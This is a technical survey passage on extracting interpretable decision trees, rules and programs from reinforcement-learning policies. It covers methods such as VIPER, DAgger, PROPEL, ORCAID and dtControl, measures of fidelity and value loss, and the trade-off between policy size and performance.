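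Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, using seven numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. The teacher, a deep Q-network, always won 21–0. To match it, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes and DAgger needed one of 7,967. To win by an average of 20 points, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. VIPER's trees are probably smaller because they don't use tests on states where any action will do.

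The weight is a crude measure because it depends on the worst action even when the student is unlikely to choose it. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0. The state gets a weight of 10, although confusing the best two actions loses only 0.1, so the tree may use tests on a distinction that hardly matters. Q-DAgger's performance guarantee also doesn't extend to VIPER, because it requires a convex loss function, which lets a learner improve without getting stuck, and decision trees don't have one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* also criticizes VIPER's trees for not achieving the best trade-off between size and performance.

 
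That 2023 paper optimises a small tree directly instead of imitating a teacher.

VIPER also needs the teacher's Q-values. A deep Q-network computes them, but networks trained by policy-gradient methods often output only action probabilities. For those networks, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probabilities instead. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) treats teachers without a Q-function as unsuitable for Q-DAgger.

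Kohler and colleagues expressed behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger as a single algorithm with different settings and used it to train about 40,000 students, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. DAgger clearly outperformed behaviour cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots, and Q-DAgger did best on Atari games. The students almost always matched their teachers on the classic control tasks but on average fell short on the robots and the Atari games. These results strongly support collecting examples from the student's own runs, but the benefit of Q-DAgger's weights seems to depend on the task.

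### When the language cannot express the teacher's policy

More data does not help if the student's form is too limited. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the teacher well. The problem is more serious for programs, because designers often restrict the programming language heavily to keep the results readable.

Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), which Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, was an early method for fitting programs to a neural teacher. Its user supplies a *sketch*, a grammar that defines which programs are allowed. For a car-racing simulator, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard type of controller that reacts to the gap between a sensor reading and a target. One of the resulting programs controls the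 accelerator. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, and 0.40 otherwise, in the simulator's units. In both cases it computes

acceleration = 3.97 × (current gap) + 0.01 × (sum of recent gaps) + 48.79 × (previous reading − current reading).

The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors, one for track position and one for engine speed. NDPS finds such programs as follows:

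1. Train a neural network by reinforcement learning and record its behaviour.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate the network, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Run the current program and add some of the situations it encounters to the records, with the network's actions, much as DAgger does.
4. List programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tune their numerical constants to bring their outputs as close as possible to the network's.
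5. Move to the closest program, and stop when the reward no longer improves.

NDPS compares programs with the network because reward is a poor guide for a step-by-step search. A small change to a program can alter the reward abruptly, and the reward for a whole race gives little information about which action was wrong.

But the program closest to the teacher isn't always the best program in the language. Suppose a teacher avoids obstacles by steering left (−1) or right (+1), toward whichever side has more room, but programs in the language can't test which side that is. If each side has more room half the time, the constant output with the smallest squared distance from the teacher's is 0, which drives straight into the obstacle. A program that always steers left disagrees with the teacher half the time but may avoid every obstacle. Rajabpour and colleagues call a student's inability to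 represent its teacher's policy a *representation gap*.

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) describes PROPEL, which addresses the gap by changing the teacher as well as the program. PROPEL starts with a simple program π and alternates between two steps. The update step holds π fixed and trains a neural network f so that the combined policy π(s) + λf(s) performs better, with λ small enough to keep the combination close to the program. The projection step uses DAgger to fit a new program to this combination. Each round's teacher is therefore an improved version of the current program, so the language is more likely to contain a good approximation of it. NDPS and VIPER correspond to a single projection from a fixed teacher.

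On one racing track, the neural network's median lap took 79 seconds, the NDPS program's 108 and the PROPEL program's 94, so PROPEL roughly halved the NDPS program's gap to the network. On the two hardest tracks, the neural network crashed in 68% and 92% of training runs, and so did the NDPS programs and VIPER trees that imitated it. PROPEL, which started from a slow hand-written controller, produced programs that crashed in 16% of runs on each track. When it started from the neural network instead, it also failed on several tracks, so part of its advantage came from starting with a reliable controller.

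PROPEL also has a theoretical guarantee that the average loss of its programs on the task approaches that of the best program in the language, apart from errors due to inexact imitation and biased training of the network. This is more useful than a comparison with the teacher, since there may be no program that can match the teacher. But the proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the policy, which is unlikely to hold for tasks like car racing.

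### Rules for continuous actions

Steering angles and motor forces vary continuously, so a tree with one fixed action per leaf needs many leaves to follow a smooth change. For Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use more expressive tests and leaves. Its tests are *oblique*, which means that they compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as in 3x + 2v ≤ 1, and can therefore follow a slanted boundary without a staircase of small steps. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the action in place of a constant. The method has four stages:

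1. **Collecting data.** ORCAID runs the teacher and groups similar states into clusters, so that frequently visited regions don't dominate. It then samples new states around the cluster centres, with a little random noise, and asks the teacher for its action in each.
2. **Building the tree.** For each candidate split, it fits a linear formula on either side and measures the remaining squared error. It tries many random splits in parallel and refines the best one if the error is still too high. It also drops variables that contribute little to the formulas in the leaves.
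3. **Merging.** If one formula fits two neighbouring regions almost as well as two separate formulas, it merges the regions and simplifies their conditions.
4. **Repeating.** As in DAgger, it runs the rules, adds states where they differ substantially from the teacher, and fits the rules again.

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must build up enough energy to climb a hill. ORCAID produced two rules that performed as well as the teacher, where x is the car's position, v is its velocity, and c₀, c₂ and c₃ are linear tests on these:

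- If c₀, c₂ or c₃ holds, accelerate by 0.8x + 0.4.
- Otherwise, accelerate by 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

ORCAID scales x and v to lie between 0 and 1, so the first formula is always positive and the second always negative. The two rules therefore push the car in opposite directions, and the three tests determine when to switch. Counting only the rules understates how much there is to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count the conditions in each rule and the coefficients in the tests and formulas, which gives a size of 16.

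ORCAID was compared with ordinary trees and two other rule-learning methods on nine control tasks. Its rules performed at least as well as the ordinary trees on every task and were much smaller on all but Half Cheetah, where the trees performed far worse. Training takes longer, about 30 minutes for Half Cheetah compared with 15 seconds for a tree. The method assumes that the teacher always takes the same action in the same state. Rules that matched the teacher's actions more closely did not always perform better, because small deviations can add up over a run.

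### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-state compression | Complete policy table, including reachable states without an action | Same actions, with the fewest partial states |
| Greedy tree (dtControl) | Complete policy table, usually computed from a full model | Same or permitted actions, but not the smallest tree |
| Behaviour cloning | Recorded states and actions | Low error only on states like those the teacher visits |
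| DAgger | Simulator and a teacher that answers queries | Bounded loss for some types of student, but not for greedy trees |
| VIPER | As for DAgger, plus the teacher's Q-values | None for the tree |
| NDPS | Simulator, neural teacher and sketch | None |
| PROPEL | Simulator, policy language and a starting policy | Approaches the best program, under strong assumptions |
| ORCAID | Simulator and a teacher that answers queries | None |

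Even when an extraction method has no guarantee, the policy it produces can be proved correct later if the policy is simple enough to analyse and a model of the environment is available. Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to extract a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball from getting past the paddle. The tree played perfectly in tests. They then gave the tree and the game's equations to Z3, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, and it found a case where the tree loses. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, so the extraction had introduced it. They added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that case, and Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses, as long as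 the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum. They could not establish whether the original network had other faults.

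## What does it mean for extracted rules to be faithful?

Extracted rules can be faithful to the original policy by choosing the same actions, achieving the same results, or describing how the policy makes its choices. Rules that do well by one of these standards can do badly by another, so calling rules "faithful" means little without specifying the standard.

### Same actions, same results

*Fidelity* measures agreement on actions. For a teacher π and a student π̂, it is

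F = Σ_s d(s) · 1[π̂(s) = π(s)],

where d(s) is the weight of state s, the weights add up to 1, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. *Value loss* compares results:

L = Σ_s μ(s) · (V^π(s) − V^π̂(s)),

where μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s. The loss is negative if the student outperforms its teacher.

Two policies that agree in every state they can reach have the same value, but disagreeing in even one of those states can make their values very different. Suppose a corridor has 100 cells, with the goal at the right-hand end. The teacher moves right in every cell, and the student does the same except in cell 60, where it moves left. The student agrees with the teacher in 98 of the 99 non-goal cells, or about 99%. The teacher always reaches the goal, but a student that starts in cell 1 walks to cell 60 and then alternates between cells 59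 and 60 forever.

Two policies can also disagree in most states and perform equally well. In an open 10 × 10 grid with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the top right, suppose one policy goes right as far as it can and then up, while the other goes up as far as it can and then right. They agree only in the nine cells below the goal and the nine cells to its left, which is 18 of the 99 cells other than the goal. Both policies follow a shortest path from every cell, so replacing one with the other makes no path longer.

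Fidelity and value loss both depend on which states are sampled. The grid policies agree in 18% of all non-goal cells, but in half of the cells that either one visits from the start. The corridor student's fidelity drops from 99% to about 50% when measured on the states it visits in a long run, because it spends most of that run alternating between two cells. Its value loss is total when runs start in cell 1, but it succeeds 39% of the time when they start in a random non-goal cell, because it reaches the goal from any cell beyond the faulty one.

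A published fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the test inputs were sampled. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, evolved neural networks that control simulated grazing animals. The networks take eleven inputs between 0 and 1, such as the amount of grass in each direction and the animal's age. For one network, they found a one-line formula: go left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, but go down if the age exceeds all three amounts. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 randomly generated inputs. Age exceeds all three grass amounts in about a quarter of such inputs, but hardly ever for a young animal with grass in view. The 99% match is therefore weak evidence that the formula matches the network in the situations the animal actually meets.

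High fidelity can also be trivial to achieve. In *ReShap* (2026), Qian, Guo and Zhao report that one of their networks for the video game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its test runs, so every student matched it.

### How small errors grow

Ross and colleagues give bounds on how much damage a student's mistakes can do. Suppose a run has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. If a behaviour-cloning student disagrees with its teacher in a share ε of the states that the *teacher* visits, then

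J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

One factor of T counts the steps at which the student might make its first mistake. The other accounts for the steps after that mistake, since a student that has left the states the teacher visits may incur the full cost at each one. With T = 99 and ε = 1/99, as in the corridor, the bound is uninformative because it allows an extra cost of 99, and no run can cost more than that.

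DAgger trains on states that the *student* visits, so ε can refer to those states instead. Apart from a small constant, the bound becomes

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε,

where u is the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The proof imagines that the student hands control to the teacher after some number of steps, then asks what changes if it hands over one step later. Only one decision changes hands, and it costs at most u if the student gets it wrong. Adding up these changes over all T steps gives uTε.

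In the corridor, each wrong move leaves the student two cells behind. Starting from cell 1, the student makes 20 wrong moves out of 99 and ends 40 cells short of the goal. The mistakes counted along the student's own path account for the whole loss, but we would count only one mistake along the teacher's path.

This bound is linear in T only if mistakes are easy to correct. If the wrong move in the corridor led into a pit, u could be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee would be no better than behaviour cloning's.

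Behaviour cloning does not always lead to quadratic growth either. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied students that minimise the logarithmic loss, which penalises assigning a low probability to the teacher's action. They proved that the performance loss grows only linearly with T if the teacher is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step, and the set of possible students includes the teacher's policy. Under these conditions, more examples reduce the chance of making any mistake in a run of any length. Length then matters only because a failed long run loses more reward than a failed short one. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance relative to the teacher did not get worse as the task became longer.

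A short rule list usually fails the last condition, because no list that short can reproduce the teacher. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting loss *misspecification error*. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested students with a similar limitation on three simulated walking and running tasks. The teachers saw the full state of the simulator, while the students saw only the last three observations. As the tasks grew from 50 to 450 steps, the gap between the behaviour-cloning students and their teachers grew faster than the task length. The DAgger students were less affected. Song and colleagues suggest that errors compound mainly because a student cannot represent its teacher, and less because it has too few examples. Their students were neural networks, but the same reasoning makes it especially important to train short rules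 on the states that the rules themselves lead to.

### When agreement and performance diverge

The bounds describe the worst case. In practice, a student that often disagrees with its teacher can even outperform it. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to run a simulated grid with 14 substations. The network chooses among 219 actions, which relieve overloaded lines by changing how equipment is connected. They recorded its actions in states where at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and used these records to build a decision tree and a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 trees. They ran each controller on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks of simulated time. Agreement in the table is the share of test states in which a student chose the teacher's most probable action.

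| Controller | Nodes | Agreement | Mean reward | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | – | 1,821 | 3 |
| Neural teacher | – | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The tree earned 23.3% more than its teacher, and the forest did equally well despite its much lower fidelity. Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several reasons. The teacher had not finished learning and still chose at random among actions it rated similarly, while the students always take their top choice. The students also learned only from stressed states, where decisions matter most. The tree's choice was among the teacher's three most probable actions in 99.9% of test states, so many of the disagreements may have been between actions of similar quality. Testing the teacher with its most probable action every time would show how much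 of the gain came from removing randomness. The mean reward also does not reflect some of the risk, as the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit in one episode that it completed.

A student with higher fidelity can even perform worse than another student of the same teacher. Qian and colleagues extracted two policies from a network that plays LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. A decision tree agreed with the network in 78% of states but earned 46% of the network's return. A logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198% of the network's return. The network itself performed poorly, so copying it more closely was no advantage.

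Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, had a stronger reason to want high fidelity, because they wanted safety guarantees for the neural networks that steer a team of drones. Analysing the networks directly was impractical, so they analysed decision trees that imitate them. Five drones exchange messages while they look for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. Trees that used only raw observations matched the networks in 78.2% of held-out examples. With hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, trees with about 1,800 internal nodes matched them in 97.9%, and trees with about 4,200 in 98.3%.

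The smaller trees' 2.1% error rate adds up over an episode of 200 steps. If the errors were independent, a drone would complete only about 1.4% of such episodes without a disagreement. Farooq and Iqbal state a worst-case bound: if an unsafe event has probability p under the trees, its probability under the networks is at most p + Hε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. Here Hε = 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, so the bound is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

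They therefore compared the results for the trees with 10,000 simulated episodes of the networks. The probability of a collision was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks. The gap was wider for capturing all three targets in time, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. The locations of the disagreements help to explain this. 68% occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% within two cells of another drone, where a collision was most likely. The comparison does not measure value loss alone, because the figures for the trees come from a model that adds some random actions and approximates the behaviour of neighbouring drones.

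An average over states hides this kind of clustering. VIPER's weights are one attempt to correct for it.

### The same computation

Rules can agree with the teacher on every action without describing how it chooses them. In the corridor, one policy could follow the rule "always go right", while another locates the goal and steps towards it. The two policies act identically when the goal is at the right-hand end, but differently when it is at the left. Rules are *mechanistically faithful* if they describe the computation that produces the actions as well as the actions.

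The power-grid tree appears to fail this test. Dmitruka and Freivalds estimated how much each controller relies on each input by scrambling the inputs. The network relied mainly on line loads, while the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected. An engineer who read the tree to learn what the network responds to would therefore probably get the wrong answer, although this method can mislead when inputs are correlated.

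Researchers can learn more about a network's computation by looking inside it. Several have done this for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error, without a planning algorithm or an explicit model of the game. Rules fitted to their moves would not reveal whether they plan ahead.

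In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on one network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

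To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues altered its activity to mark a short route as unused and point towards a longer one. When they altered the final layer, the network took the longer route in 98.8% of levels designed to redirect the player and 80.6% of levels designed to redirect a box. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of these levels, respectively.

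In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Rules that copied its actions perfectly would include the circling but not the reason for it.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the algorithm in such a network's weights. The network stores its plans in *path channels*, grids of numbers that record which way the player or a box will move from each square. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by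 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing so to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

This knowledge also let Taufeeque and colleagues intervene in a new way. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Their account leaves 21 of the 96 channels unexplained. It is also a poor substitute for concise rules, since nobody could easily use it to choose a move by hand.

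### Explaining a network or replacing it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models that are interpretable from the start. An explanation that matched a network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and users can't tell when. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, which undermines trust in both the explanation and the model. Using an explanation also means checking two models for faults instead of one.

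Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, so the formula could predict the scores well yet misdescribe how COMPAS computes them. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

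*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and people rely on experts whose explanations don't match how they reached their judgements. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the AI system also highlighted the relevant parts of the image. But it acknowledges that in other studies explanations made people over-rely on a system or perform worse. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recommends refining such explanations and testing them systematically instead of abandoning them.

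Most of the evidence on both sides concerns single predictions. It doesn't carry over directly to policies, where misdescribing one state can leave the agent walking back and forth forever instead of reaching the goal. Rudin's case for equal accuracy likewise rests mainly on data with a few meaningful features, and a controller that works from camera images may have no such features.

Unlike most explanations, an extracted policy can also replace the policy it explains. If the power-grid tree replaces its network, its disagreements with the network are harmless in themselves, and engineers can judge the tree by its own performance and safety. But if the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the tree is wrong about the network's preferred action in more than a fifth of the test states. Similarly, the safety analysis for the drones applies to the trees, and extending it to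 the networks depends on the simulations. Flying the drones with the trees would remove the need for that extension, though the analysis would still rely on its approximate model of the other drones.

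## How much performance does a shorter policy cost?

The performance lost by shortening a policy is the difference in value between the longer policy and the shorter one. In most published measurements, policies can become much shorter with little loss before their performance drops sharply. The length at which it drops depends on the task, the tests that the rules may use, and the method that produced the rules.

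The first reductions in a tree's size can lose little or no performance. The hillside robot's tree shrank from 33 nodes to 21 with no loss and to 5 at ε = 0.001. The robot may slide back into an obstacle as it moves straight up to the top edge, and the optimal policy sometimes moves right to reduce that risk. Many of the other nodes in the larger trees deal with risks of similar size.

### Safe and aggressive cuts

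dtControl 2+ε, the tool that Kinská and colleagues built, starts by having Storm compute the optimal value and an optimal controller. Where several actions are equally good, the tool can keep more than one of them, because a leaf covers more states if each state accepts several actions. For goals that the agent must reach, it keeps only actions with some chance of bringing the agent closer, so that the tree can't send it back and forth forever. It then deletes four kinds of state from the table:

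- states where every available action is acceptable, including those with only one action;
- states where the best and worst possible behaviour from then on differ by less than ε in the probability of success;
- states from which the agent is certain to arrive at the same later state, whatever it does;
- states that the agent can't reach from the initial state with the actions still in the table.

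Kinská and colleagues prove that these cuts are *safe*, meaning that any controller consistent with the remaining table is within ε of optimal. Only the second cut uses any of the permitted error, and its errors don't add up from state to state because the difference between best and worst behaviour already includes any later losses. On average, less than 1% of a model's states remain in the table.

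*Aggressive* cuts come without a guarantee. While building the tree, the tool may stop splitting a group of states once most of them share an action, and choose the leaf's action by weighted vote. It then prunes the tree by trying a single leaf in place of each test that has two leaves below it, and keeping the replacement that loses the least value. It repeats this until every further replacement would lose more than ε.

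Storm checks the result by computing the value of the tree itself. If the tree falls short, the tool makes the rule for early stopping stricter and builds the tree again. By the sixth attempt, it no longer stops early. The check matters in practice because when Kinská and colleagues reimplemented a 2015 method that uses similar shortcuts, some of its trees lost more than ε.

### What a one-node tree explains

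Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 verification benchmarks, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They count a tree as explainable if it has at most 15 nodes. They ran twelve configurations and kept the smallest tree for each benchmark. This gave 15 explainable trees with no allowed error (ε = 0), 28 at ε = 0.000001 and 30 at ε = 0.01. The increase from 15 to 28 exaggerates the benefit of allowing a tiny error, because at ε = 0 the tool failed on several models where numerical errors had made Storm's controller slightly suboptimal.

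At ε = 0.01, 18 of the trees had a single node. A single-node tree specifies one action, and the agent picks at random whenever that action is unavailable.

Sometimes one node is enough because the decisions make no difference. In the Israeli–Jalfon protocol, several processes hold tokens, and a scheduler chooses which of them acts next. That process passes its token to a random neighbour, and two tokens that meet become one. The goal is to end up with a single token, which happens with probability 1 under every schedule. For ten processes, the earlier dtControl 2 produced a tree of 1,317 nodes that recorded only arbitrary choices. For twenty processes, Andriushchenko and colleagues report a dtControl tree with about 393,000 tests, although a tree with no tests is optimal. Shortening these trees loses no performance, and the useful explanation is that the scheduler's choices don't affect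 whether the goal is reached.

In other models, the permitted error removes a decision that does matter a little. In one benchmark, two stations share a communication line and should deliver their messages as quickly as possible. dtControl 2 needed 125 nodes. At ε = 0.000001, five nodes remain:

- Is station 1 starting or transmitting?
  - Yes: is the line free of collisions?
    - Yes: **let station 1 finish**
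    - No: **handle the collision**
  - No: **let station 2 finish**

At ε = 0.01, the question about collisions disappears and the tree has three nodes. A reader of this smaller tree would not learn that collisions need handling, though the random choice among available actions presumably deals with them well enough.

A small tree may also choose poor actions in states that the agent seldom visits, because ε limits the loss only from the initial state. An operator who takes over halfway through a run, in an unusual situation, therefore can't be sure that the tree's actions are good there.

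The limit is also absolute, so it is loose for rare events. If the best controller fails in 0.1% of runs, a tree with ε = 0.01 may fail in 1.1%, eleven times as often. If the best achievable probability of success is below ε, the pruning procedure returns a trivial tree, because even certain failure is within ε of optimal.

Some models need large trees even with this allowance. In a protocol where four processes toss coins to agree on a value, the smallest tree for minimising the expected number of steps had 435 nodes at ε = 0.01.

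### Searching among small trees

dtControl 2+ε starts from an optimal controller and removes what it can. dtPaynt, the tool that Andriushchenko and colleagues developed, searches for the best policy that fits in a tree of a given depth. There are far too many trees to try one by one, so it rules out whole families of them:

1. For each state, find the actions that at least one tree in the family could choose there.
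2. Compute the best policy that uses only these actions, ignoring whether a single tree could make all the choices together. No tree in the family can do better than this policy.
3. If the policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the family.
4. If one tree in the family does represent the policy, record that tree as the new best.
5. Otherwise, split the family in two and repeat the procedure on each part.

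Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the search 20 minutes for each model and each tree depth up to 8. They scored each tree on a scale where 0 is the value of choosing actions at random and 1 is the optimal value. The table compares some of these trees with the trees dtControl built for an optimal policy, measuring size by the number of tests.

| Model | Reduction in tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | 16 times fewer | 1 |
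| Rabin's mutual exclusion protocol | 2 times fewer | 1 |
| Consensus protocol | 38 times fewer | 0.93 |
| Maze (maze-7) | 25 times fewer | 0.76 |

The consensus tree has only ten tests, so most of the tests in dtControl's tree for that model add the last 7% of the score. In the first two rows, the smaller tree is as good as the larger one.

In the maze and two other models, good trees need a depth of more than 8, and dtPaynt found none that came close to optimal. It can also do worse than a greedy method on an easy case. For a large model of the FireWire protocol, it searched only to depth 4 and found a tree with 8 tests and a score of 0.85, while the greedy method dtControl represented an optimal policy with 12 tests. The dtPaynt tree had only four fewer tests but scored 15% below optimal, probably because of the depth limit.

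These difficulties probably have no efficient solution, because finding a minimal decision tree is NP-complete, and Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for a tree of fixed shape is NP-hard. A published tree size is therefore usually only an upper limit on the size needed. dtPaynt aims for the smallest possible depth, but it solved only 15 of Kinská and colleagues' 38 benchmarks, and in nine cases its trees were larger than those of dtControl 2+ε. Measured trade-offs thus tend to overstate how much performance a shorter policy loses.

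Andriushchenko and colleagues combined the two approaches by using dtPaynt to replace subtrees of large dtControl trees one at a time, allowing a total performance loss of up to 1%. For a version of the shared communication line with 1.5 million states, this reduced the tree from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour. For a larger consensus model, it reduced the tree only from 841 tests to 452 in an hour.

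### Missing tests and arbitrary choices

Volk and colleagues got a small decision tree for First Orchard only when they both added suitable tests and stopped requiring the tree to match Storm's arbitrary tie-breaking.

A smaller version of the problem shows how much each change contributes. Suppose only apples and cherries are left, with one to four pieces of each, and the die shows the basket. The player should pick whichever fruit has more pieces, or either if they are tied.

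If the tree may only compare one number with a constant, as in "apples ≤ 2", it has to follow the diagonal between "more apples" and "more cherries" in steps. Suppose the policy picks apples in every tie. Any tree that reproduces it needs at least six tests. If the tree may choose freely in ties, three tests are enough:

- Apples ≤ 1?
  - Yes: **pick cherries**
  - No: cherries ≤ 2?
    - Yes: **pick apples**
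    - No: apples ≤ 3?
      - Yes: **pick cherries**
      - No: **pick apples**

The single test "are there more apples than cherries?" is enough only if the given policy also breaks ties consistently. If the policy picks apples when there is one of each, cherries when there are two of each, and apples again when there are three, the tree needs more tests just to reproduce these choices.

The full game has four kinds of fruit and many more ties, so it needed both changes. Volk and colleagues made the new tests by hand, using their knowledge of the game. dtControl 2+ε automates part of this step by taking candidate tests from the conditions in the model's source code that define when each action is possible. These conditions are often relevant, but they would include "the most plentiful fruit" only if the game's rules used it.

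### Comparing trees, formulas and networks

Reinforcement learning researchers usually have no complete model from which to compute the optimal value, so they compare a short policy with its teacher or with a score at which they consider the task solved. Kohler and colleagues did this for roughly 40,000 student policies. Node counts aren't comparable across trees, formulas and networks, so they needed other measures of readability.

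They start from *simulatability*, which is how easily a person could work out a policy's actions by hand. It involves both the effort of computing a single action, which they approximate by the time a computer takes to do so, and the effort of reading the whole policy, which they approximate by its size in bytes. These can differ greatly. For example, a balanced tree with 1,023 tests is long to read, but choosing an action takes only ten of them.

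Both measures would be misleading for policies in their usual form, because software libraries hide the arithmetic in a single command and may speed it up for some forms but not others. Kohler and colleagues therefore *unfold* each policy into a plain Python program that writes out every operation and performs them one after another. For example, an unfolded linear policy for Mountain Car computes three weighted sums of position and velocity, then compares them to find the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same form had almost the same readability score regardless of size, which contradicts studies where people found larger trees harder to understand.

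After unfolding, trees were quicker to evaluate than neural networks, but networks could be shorter than trees with a similar number of parameters. The ranking of policy forms by readability therefore depends on whether it is based on evaluation time or length. Neither measure accounts for whether the variables mean anything to the reader, or for how much harder people find it to multiply two decimals than to compare them, a difference that is small for a processor. Experiments with people are needed to test whether these measures predict human understanding.

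No form of policy offered the best trade-off on every task. On LunarLander, a small neural network combined reward and readability best, and on Pong a tree did, whichever measure Kohler and colleagues used. The least readable policies did not solve Pong, so simplicity did not hurt performance there. None of the students solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 numbers. That result covers only small students, since the trees were trained with size settings of at most 128 nodes and the largest networks had two layers of 16 units.

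How much performance a short policy appears to lose also depends on the standard chosen. Kohler and colleagues found fairly readable policies that solved HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, but they counted 3,000 points as solving it, and a neural network can score almost three times as much.

### Distilling first, then pruning

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared trees directly with their teachers. They first distilled networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, with these average rewards:

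| Task | Neural teacher | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree for CartPole lost 2% of the reward, while those for HalfCheetah and Walker2d lost 44% and 54%. On LunarLander the tree did better than its teacher, and Ringer and Tokic think the teacher may have been overfitted.

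All of these differences arose before any pruning. Ringer and Tokic suggest that 1,024 leaves were too few for the two robots, but other limits of the method may have contributed. Both robots have six motors that need continuously varying forces, but each leaf can output only one fixed combination of forces. On HalfCheetah, Bastani and colleagues' much larger tree came within about 4% of a weaker teacher, and ORCAID's linear formulas did far better than ordinary trees. Ringer and Tokic also describe training only on examples the teacher generated, as in behaviour cloning. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

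They then pruned the trees in three ways. The first method cuts branches below a certain depth, and the second cuts branches in groups of states where one action already dominates. The third runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. If the reward falls too far, it restores the batch and tries removing each half separately. This protects nodes that the policy rarely visits but that are important for its reward. The third method did best on most tasks, which suggests that a tree's structure alone is a poor guide to which branches matter.

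On most tasks, reward declined slowly as the trees shrank and then dropped abruptly. Pruning the CartPole tree from eight leaves to six did not lower its reward. On a few tasks, pruning briefly raised the reward.

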